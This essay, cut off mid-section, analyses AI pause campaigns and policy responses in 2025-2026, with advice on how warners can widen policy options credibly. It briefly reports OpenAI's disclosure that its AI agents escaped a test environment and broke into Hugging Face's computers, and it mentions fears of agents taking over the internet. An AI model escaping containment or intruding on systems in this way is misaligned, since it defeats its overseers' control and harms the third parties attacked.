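In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a $100 million political fund to support politicians friendly to AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*. The fund opposed tougher AI laws in general. That autumn David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by a few billionaires, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI also subpoenaed several non-profits, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, the company said it did so because it was suspicious that several groups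 had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued to stop it. None of these disputes was mainly about a pause.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The range of signatories made the demand harder to dismiss as the view of one faction, but it does not show that legislators had become willing to vote for it.

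Yudkowsky's passage on airstrikes gave critics an obvious quotation, but the better-documented attacks concern his prediction of extinction. After the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, traced the suspect's change of heart about AI to reading AI critics such as Yudkowsky. It then compared the suspect's manifesto with the language of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The writer said that Amodei bore no responsibility for the attack, but the comparison still linked him to it, although he runs an AI company and had never asked for a halt. People who describe the danger in similar terms can evidently share the blame even if they don't propose the drastic remedy.

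### Data centres and the order on Fable 5

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht reports that moderates, including the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, rejected it within hours. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns. The bill divided Democrats, did not unite the two parties behind it, and made no further progress that year.

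Three months later, on 12 June, the government issued an order that looked more like a halt. It required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). A law firm briefing on Mondaq, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

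The order did not pause AI development, since Anthropic's other models stayed available and nothing in the order stopped the company from training new ones. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round a safeguard, which might let people use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* adds that the government had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have influenced the decision, though it was showing signs of easing. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

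Even so, officials had shown that they could take a leading model off the market overnight. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, they also persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. In 2023 many people would have called either step impossible.

### Congress and the companies after the Hugging Face intrusion

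In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Lawmakers from both parties proposed new rules in the following weeks. The table lists four bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

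| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to keep a way of shutting down advanced systems |
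| Stop Rogue AI Act (announced in September) | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Ask a federal standards agency for ways to find and control AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently, and pause the most advanced development until a new department has written safety rules |

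Of these, the FRONTIER Act is the most useful for judging how far the range of options had moved. It is a moderate bill with sponsors from both parties, yet it would let the government halt a company's work in an emergency. Leicht had argued in March that no moderates were offering a gentler version of a pause. The bill's power to suspend development under stated conditions comes close to one, although its sponsors may have been thinking of Hugging Face rather than the people who wanted a pause.

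The companies slowed down too. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, after further incidents. Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

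In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

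Trump dismissed the idea two days later. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". People usually find a speaker more credible for arguing against their own interests, but Trump seems to have found it suspicious. His reply also resembles solution aversion, since he rejected the danger and the remedy together, though he may already have doubted the danger. As in the Rwandan case, more powerful messengers were no more successful.

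Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 and 24 September. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) placed it amid "industry and government calls for a pause", a phrase that blurs the difference between what Amodei had asked for and what the sponsors wanted. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning such systems until the new department was ready. It also reports that anyone who recklessly broke certain rules could face 20 years in prison.

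Several people who worked at AI companies supported the bill under their own names, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These supporters evidently thought speaking out would not seriously harm them, or was worth the risk. Sanders also expected some damage to his reputation, telling reporters he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be a father and grandfather asleep at the wheel.

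On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators, so one of the milder requests had made some progress even though the administration still refused to slow AI down.

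### The midterm elections and the November proposals

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa defeated Texas's sitting governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and that voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on them. The political funds that supported AI achieved almost nothing with their spending. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity that companies planned to add in the United States.

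These are the only measures resembling a halt that voters have directly approved. But they restrict buildings in particular places, and a company can build elsewhere.

The day after the election, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda "on Day 1". Casar agreed. Neither measure is likely to become law while Trump is president. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the morning after the vote, reported that the Democrats looked likely to hold up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes about 67 there and 290 in the House. Trump reminded Congress of his veto, and an investment manager quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expected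 him to use it immediately against a federal moratorium on data centres.

Milder laws are more likely to pass. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says the need for 60 votes favours bipartisan proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim even thought Trump might sign a law on frontier models in early 2027.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", then proposed laws that would limit its speed. Regulators could bar a company from training or releasing models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. To slow the use of AI to build better AI, the laws would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

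Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic also held back its own next top model. The main training run, due in November, would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that smaller research projects continued. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed an adjustable cap on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

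Amodei was still using a pause as the example of a policy that goes too far, which is what Leahy and Gabe had complained about in 2023. But the policy he presented as reasonable had become much stricter. People who favoured a pause wanted more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserted that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs, without really arguing for it.

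### Elmore's claim that the window moved

Elmore thinks people have already forgotten how impossible a pause once seemed. When she began organising PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible, that voters cared little about AI and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, which she wrote the day after the order on Fable 5, she argues that all of this changed in barely three years.

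She says Americans now rank the danger of AI above abortion and guns, but does not name the poll. She also recalls that a six-month pause polled well soon after the 2023 letter. If so, the public already supported a pause and has since come to care more about the issue. The experts had conceded that the idea was popular when they told her it lacked urgency.

In an NBC News exit poll in November 2026, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine two subjects, counting voters worried about electricity bills together with those worried about extinction. They also do not show how many voters want a pause. Hashim judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests.

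Elmore also cites Mitt Romney, a mainstream politician and former Republican presidential candidate, who had just called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". His statement shows little about what a serving senator could safely say, because he no longer had a Senate seat to lose and, by Elmore's account, had already written a bill on AI safety in 2024.

She calls the order on Fable 5 "a partial pause", which overstates it, since development continued. Her last example is Sacks, who had opposed AI regulation. He shared a newspaper column arguing that development should stop immediately if the direst warnings of company heads were true, and added "Yes". He could agree with that argument and still think the warnings false. He had earlier accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it, so he may have been mocking the company for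 continuing to build something it called so dangerous.

Events in the months after Elmore wrote support her argument better than her own examples do. By the end of September, each house of Congress had a bill for a pause, a moderate bill included an emergency power to suspend development, and the biggest laboratories had publicly asked for development to go slower. She was right that the range of options being considered was changing, and the experts she quotes were too confident about what was impossible. But she does not show that calls for a pause caused the change.

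### Rival explanations

The Hugging Face intrusion is the most obvious alternative explanation. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Gottheimer and Lawler cited it when they announced their bill, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet. But the intrusion cannot explain anything that happened before July, including the data-centre bill, the order on Fable 5 and the changes Elmore described.

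Faster progress in AI, Amodei's other reason, can explain more of what happened in this period. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also said that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. If his account is accurate, the pause letter did not persuade him. This fits Shlegeris's view that opinion in Washington changed because AI became more capable.

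But people are not always good judges of what influenced them, and the head of an AI company has little reason to credit those who want to close it. Amodei's first essay linked its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of AI companies had published in July. That letter is more likely to have influenced him than the 2023 one, and he took from it the idea of pacing rather than a halt.

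Fears about jobs, electricity prices and the power of technology companies explain much of the vote against data centres. Some of the hostility was local. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* recounts that in the spring someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had approved a data centre, leaving a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Fear of extinction isn't needed to explain any of this, and voters may well have adopted restrictions that pause campaigners welcome without hearing any argument for a pause.

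Company interests could explain why executives began to ask for regulation. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports several suspicions, including that established companies may want rules that burden smaller rivals. A journalist at Semafor suggested that a slowdown would help the laboratories financially, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued, however, that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, and lose power when the public is paying attention.

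These interests help to explain the content of the executives' request better than its timing. Leading companies would presumably prefer shared speed limits to a halt at any time, and costs were already rising before September, when the intrusion occurred. Companies in the business also have different interests. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the call to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if the laboratories trained fewer models.

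Even so, the earlier proposals probably influenced some of the bills. A break-in by AI agents is an obvious reason to require a shutdown switch or better monitoring, as most of the bills that followed it did in some form, but a much less obvious reason to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders and Casar proposed such a ban eleven months after the Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition, and Leicht reported in March that Sanders was repeating the arguments of prominent safety advocates and engaging with them publicly. The campaign therefore very likely influenced Sanders. It is harder to say whether his bill made colleagues more willing to support the FRONTIER Act, or whether they would have supported it anyway after July.

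### What would show that the proposals had an effect?

Drafts and correspondence would be the most direct evidence of influence. If a legislator's staff had copied an emergency power from a pause campaign's proposal, or had written that the Sanders bill made it easier for them to support audits, we could trace at least one measure to a call for a halt. The timing of public events is much weaker evidence, because the proposals, the incidents and the advances in AI all came close together.

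A campaign could also run an experiment. It could brief 100 of 200 legislators, chosen at random, on the case for a pause. Researchers would ask all 200, before the briefings and again a year later, whether they could publicly support a pause without endangering their seats. To use invented numbers, suppose ten in each group said yes at first, an incident like the one in July followed, and 36 of those briefed and 30 of the rest then said yes. Both groups heard about the incident, so only the difference of six could be due to the briefings, and with groups this small, even that might be chance. A campaign that simply counts its supporters before and after such an incident will therefore overestimate its influence.

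Comparing countries would be less precise but easier. Legislators in Britain, Germany and Japan all read about Hugging Face, but campaigners for a pause have been much more active in some countries than in others. If parliaments with little exposure to the campaign proposed similar emergency powers just as quickly, the campaign was probably not the reason.

The effect on the authors' credibility is even less clear. No published survey appears to have asked the same people, before and after a call for a halt, how competent and honest they thought Yudkowsky, the Future of Life Institute or Sanders was. The available evidence consists of jokes at a briefing, hostile articles, invitations and endorsements, mostly from people who already had strong views. A useful study would also include someone who gives the same warning without asking for a halt. Trump called the danger a hoax when the request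 was only to slow down, so campaigners would probably still meet some disbelief if they asked for less.

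## How can a warner press for a wider range of options without seeming alarmist?

A warner can list the unwelcome measure beside milder ones, state its drawbacks, say how likely the danger is and explain what evidence would justify the measure. Nobody seems to have tested all these steps together. Experiments support giving probabilities and warning jointly with others. Most of the other advice comes from past cases or from people describing their own lobbying, who have an interest in believing that it worked.

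### What ControlAI says it learned from briefing lawmakers

The most detailed account comes from ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its parliamentary team, led by Leticia García Martínez, asked each lawmaker it met to support a short public statement. The statement cites a warning by scientists and company heads about the risk of extinction from AI, says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

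García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported a statement containing the word "extinction". Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on had said nobody would sign anything with that word in it. She counted signatures because parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time.

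By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten were the hardest to win. The number of supporters then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, after which they began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange.

Much of her advice addresses lawmakers' limited time and background knowledge. An MP typically has three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She recommends explaining how AI works before describing how it might escape control. She also tells campaigners to give every party the same message and to decide in advance which details they would concede. A campaigner for a carbon price, for example, may prefer a tax but accept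 tradable permits.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a later assessment by lgonza, puts the total at 125 signatories by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. It estimates that about 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment comes from a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest that lgonza declares. It compares the campaign with Zero Hour, which took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill, or roughly 45 a year, compared with 94 a year for ControlAI.

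The comparison overstates ControlAI's success, because Zero Hour wanted support for a particular bill, whereas ControlAI's statement asked the government to keep an existing promise to regulate. Lawmakers who signed it endorsed an alarming description of the danger, but not a remedy that the government regarded as unacceptable. The results therefore show that many lawmakers will sign a warning that uses the word "extinction", which the early advisers had denied. They are much weaker evidence about whether lawmakers will support a halt.

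A letter of September 2026 is better evidence on that point. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had drafted the bill they wanted him to back, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced it three days before the letter. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

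The briefings alone do not explain the letter, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. García Martínez herself says that the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development also influenced lawmakers. She met only people who agreed to a meeting, and ControlAI did not test a milder statement on a comparison group, so the word "extinction" may have put off potential signatories without ControlAI knowing.

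We also can't infer much from the results about ministers, who would have to carry out a drastic measure. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Stating the danger and the remedy separately

The engineer in the dam example could give the minister one report on the cracks and another on what to do about them. The minister could then accept the measurements, or ask other experts to check them, while rejecting the plan to drain the reservoir. The evidence for this method comes from the accounts of practitioners, who disagree about it.

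ControlAI began with the danger and a general call for regulation, then made the case for a prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the problem. But one parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions a next step much earlier. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* advises experts to propose a solution at the same time as the problem, and says small, concrete ideas are more likely to succeed than grand ones. Witte's theory of fear suggests that people may stop listening to a frightening warning if they see nothing they can do.

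A warner can first ask the government to check the danger, rather than to adopt a remedy. An engineer worried about a dam, for example, could ask the minister to send a second team to measure it, and could give the minister a separate paper on remedies at the same meeting.

Waiting months to name the remedy is riskier. A lawmaker who signs a call for regulation and learns a year later that the organisers always wanted a prohibition may feel tricked and begin to doubt the organisers' claims about the danger. Warners can avoid this by saying at the start that they favour a stronger measure and will argue for it separately.

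### Offering several options

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made the best-known case for presenting options in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He describes four roles for an expert. As a "pure scientist", the engineer would publish the measurements and take no interest in how the minister used them. A "science arbiter" would answer the minister's factual questions, such as how fast the cracks are growing. An "issue advocate" would argue for draining the reservoir. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" would set out a wide range of measures and let the minister choose according to the government's priorities.

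Pielke thinks an expert's proper role depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching a group of people who all want to survive, information about its path is enough for them to decide what to do. Scientific information does very little to resolve a dispute about abortion, because people hold different values. In disputes of that kind, he thinks experts should either argue openly for a policy or widen the range of options. He objects most to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim that science requires the policy they prefer.

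Critics reply that choosing which options to list is a form of advocacy. The engineer could make a five-metre reduction in the water level look attractive by placing it between a useless measure and a frightening one, and the survey experiments on American politics suggest that this would work. Pielke recommends that groups of experts with varied views do the brokering, because one person rarely thinks of every option. The engineer can also invite officials and critics to add measures, and use the same method to estimate the cost of each.

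Experiments have tested part of this approach, but they do not show that listing options protects an expert's credibility better than recommending one. Dr Wilson, a fictional expert, remained credible both when listing pros and cons and when calling for limits on coal emissions. The stronger reason to offer a list is that it tells the minister what each choice would involve.

### Admitting that a measure is unacceptable now

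The engineer could tell the minister, "I know you can't drain the reservoir this winter, but you could if the neighbouring country agreed to sell us electricity for three months." This shows that the engineer understands the minister's difficulty and gives officials something to work on.

The history of CFCs indirectly supports asking what would make a measure acceptable. Producers accepted international limits only once they could expect to sell a substitute, so a campaigner who asked that question in 1980 could have pressed for research on substitutes.

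AI companies sometimes state such conditions too. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the Labour peer Lord Hunt, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries would follow suit. His condition shows governments that an agreement is missing, but it commits him to very little, because he has nothing to do until his rivals act. His statement would be more useful to governments if he also said what Google DeepMind would do to bring about an agreement.

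The main danger is conceding too much. When an expert says publicly that no government would accept a measure, officials can quote the expert as proof. ControlAI would have made this mistake if it had trusted the early advice about the word "extinction". García Martínez now asks how many people a piece of advice comes from, and wants far more evidence before changing a central message than a minor one. But a larger sample would not always have helped her. Those staffers and MPs were predicting what other people would do, and twenty of them could have shared the same mistaken assumption, so asking lawmakers to sign was a better test.

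### Conditional proposals

A warner can propose a measure that takes effect only if a stated sign appears. Suppose the engineer asks the minister to agree now to drain the reservoir if seepage through the dam doubles within a week. The minister puts the chance of that happening at 10%, and the engineer puts it at 80%. If draining the reservoir would cause a winter of power cuts costing £5 billion, the minister expects the promise to cost £500 million, while the engineer expects it to cost £4 billion. The minister's doubts about the danger therefore lower the expected cost of agreeing.

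The proposal has to specify what sign will trigger the measure, who will look for it, what happens next and when the measure ends. A promise to act "if the dam becomes unsafe" postpones the argument over what counts as unsafe. The sign must also come early enough to act on. If emptying the reservoir takes three weeks, a doubling of seepage one week before the dam fails comes too late. Officials may be tempted to raise the threshold as the measurements approach it, so setting it in law is safer than relying on their assurance.

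Thresholds can also go out of date. The Sanders and Casar bill has a condition for ending its pause but none for starting it. The Standard reports that the head of the new department would adjust its computing threshold every year.

The evidence is that legislators have taken up conditional proposals, not that these proposals have averted a disaster. In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that he had drafted with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale loss of life or disrupt critical infrastructure. Limiting the power to emergencies did not win over the government, which later rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The article adds that such a power would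 work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it.

In November, however, a House of Commons select committee recommended something similar. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a proposed regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control. By then, a call for a conditional halt was much closer to mainstream opinion in Parliament than a call for an immediate ban.

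### Giving probabilities

Experiments support stating a probability more directly than they support most of the other methods. Caviola and colleagues found that when a danger did not materialise, people kept more trust in a warner who had stated a probability. Practitioners mostly agree. García Martínez thinks lawmakers are suspicious of confident performers and respond better to someone who says how certain they are and who tells lawmakers to take remarks outside the speaker's own field "with a pinch of salt".

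The World Economic Forum article recommends giving probabilities too, but tells experts to avoid words such as "could" and "might". An expert can follow both recommendations by stating a probability firmly, which fits Soares's advice to speak confidently.

The article's advice to add as much detail as possible needs more care, because it relies on a mistake people make about probability. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people judged a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The Californian flood cannot be more likely, because it would also be a flood in North America. An engineer who describes a dam's east wall collapsing during a storm in March will make the danger easier to imagine, but should first give the probability of the dam failing in any way.

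Probabilities are unconvincing when little evidence supports them. If one engineer says 5% and another says 60%, a minister may conclude that both are guessing. It helps to give the range, explain why the estimates differ and say what measurement would narrow the gap.

Officials may heed a warning even when the warner admits uncertainty. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that Britain's AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he called the moment a "tipping point" for the world and said controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. He used strong language despite the institute's uncertainty, although he had other reasons for concern, including a recent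 cyberattack on a government department that he said AI tools had made possible.

### Joint statements

If people warn together, nobody has to speak first. Experiments by Caviola and colleagues support this method, as does ControlAI's difficulty in getting its first ten signatories. An organiser can reduce the risk to early signatories by promising not to publish any names until, say, 20 people have signed.

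A joint statement also lends credibility to a messenger who has little. García Martínez says that if she told lawmakers herself that AI could cause extinction, they would ask "How so?" and she would lack the authority to convince them. So she showed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and watched them read the names. When lawmakers objected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investors, she pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak out, and to employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

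A statement usually has to be vague to attract many signatories. The 2023 statement called for making extinction risk a global priority but proposed no measures. Amodei signed it but opposes a pause. A campaigner who cites the signatories in support of a halt should therefore explain that they agreed about the danger, not the remedy. Many of them may also have relied on the same few researchers, so the number of signatures could overstate how many people judged the danger independently.

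### Dividing roles between organisations

One organisation can measure the danger, another can estimate the cost of remedies and a third can campaign for one of them. The Commons committee proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The institute could then report an alarming result without appearing to ask for a halt.

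Cases from intelligence work give some support to keeping evidence separate from advocacy, though analysts who did so sometimes left officials without a proposed response. Experiments give less support to the radical flank effect than campaigners tend to assume, because radical aims did not reliably help moderate groups.

The division can also be less real than it looks. Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a debate on superintelligence by thanking the group for helping to prepare his speech, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records. A minister who hears from a campaign group, an MP and a peer may count three independent voices, and feel misled on learning that the group had helped the other two. Fairfax avoided that problem by disclosing the help.

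### Preparing plans for a policy window

A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which a government can adopt a measure it previously ignored. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing officials, legislators and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy.

Kingdon describes three "streams" that mostly run independently. In the problem stream, an accident or a new statistic draws attention to a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of minister and the public mood. A window opens when a change in problems or politics gives specialists a chance to connect their proposal to both. It soon closes, because attention moves on, officials leave, or people feel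 they have dealt with the matter.

On this account, a proposal must exist before the shock. Kingdon calls the preparatory work "softening up", and it includes speeches, reports and bills that have no immediate chance of passing. The Mondaq article similarly describes private members' bills as a way to raise awareness and press the government rather than a realistic route to legislation. For the dam, preparation would mean a timetable for draining the reservoir, a draft agreement to import electricity and a list of hospitals that need generators.

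Two cases support this method. Britain had no lockdown plan in March 2020 and had to improvise one. ControlAI, by contrast, had more than a hundred supporters in British legislatures before the Hugging Face intrusion. Days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Luciana Berger, a peer who supports the campaign, cited it in an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026). Sobel's bill followed in September.

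The effect of this preparation is unclear. The lawmakers' letter had asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and in November he said he would seek one. But he proposed safeguards instead of a ban: human control of AI systems, reporting of risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, and nothing in the reports connects his plan to the letter.

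Warners who act quickly after a disaster can look as if they welcome it. In September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs ControlAI, called the public outcry "a prime opportunity" to start working towards an international prohibition. He meant an opportunity to prevent deaths, but an opponent could easily quote the phrase against him.

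Publishing a plan before a disaster gives the warner some protection, because people can see that the warner did not invent it to fit the news. Warners should also say whether their remedy would have prevented what happened. Better containment might have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a ban on superintelligence would not obviously have done so, because the agents were not superintelligent. A campaigner can argue that the attack was a sign of worse to come, but should make clear that this is a prediction.

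### Does talk of extinction put the public off?

Lawmakers in a 45-minute briefing are more patient than most audiences. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilise the general public, and that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and danger to children.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs came first on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

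The method ranks messages well but cannot show whether any of them works. Some theme has to come last, even if all six would move people to act. Respondents only chose between sentences, and nobody measured whether they signed a petition or wrote to a legislator. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the survey may therefore lead to less action than one would expect from its score.

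Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, and a poorly chosen sentence could have done the same for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute their results to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and engaging less with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and did not test it on AI.

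The study is still reasonable evidence that a short message about extinction was a weak way to win over Americans in late 2025. It does not contradict ControlAI's experience, because a lawmaker who asks questions for most of an hour learns much more than someone reading one sentence. It also predates the Hugging Face intrusion, which gave people a concrete example of AI systems escaping control. It tested descriptions of the danger, so it doesn't show whether asking for a halt would put people off.

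Starting with familiar harms has drawbacks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they concede that governments might stop at age restrictions. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs is also hiding the main reason for the campaign, which could damage trust later. Campaigners would be more honest if they began with a familiar harm and then explained why they expect worse.

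### One proposal written three ways

Suppose a group of AI researchers wants governments to agree on an international halt to the training of more powerful AI systems, which would begin only if tests showed that developers were losing control. They could write to ministers with a bare demand:

> Governments must agree now to stop training advanced AI as soon as it begins to escape human control, because anything less would risk the lives of everyone on Earth.

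The letter is clear about what the researchers want and short enough for a newspaper to print in full. But ministers cannot tell from it what would count as escaping control, who would decide, or how long the halt would last. They also cannot judge whether the benefits of a halt would outweigh the harms. Readers who dislike the idea may overlook the condition and remember a call to shut down AI and the claim that everyone might die.

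The researchers might instead write a vague appeal for caution:

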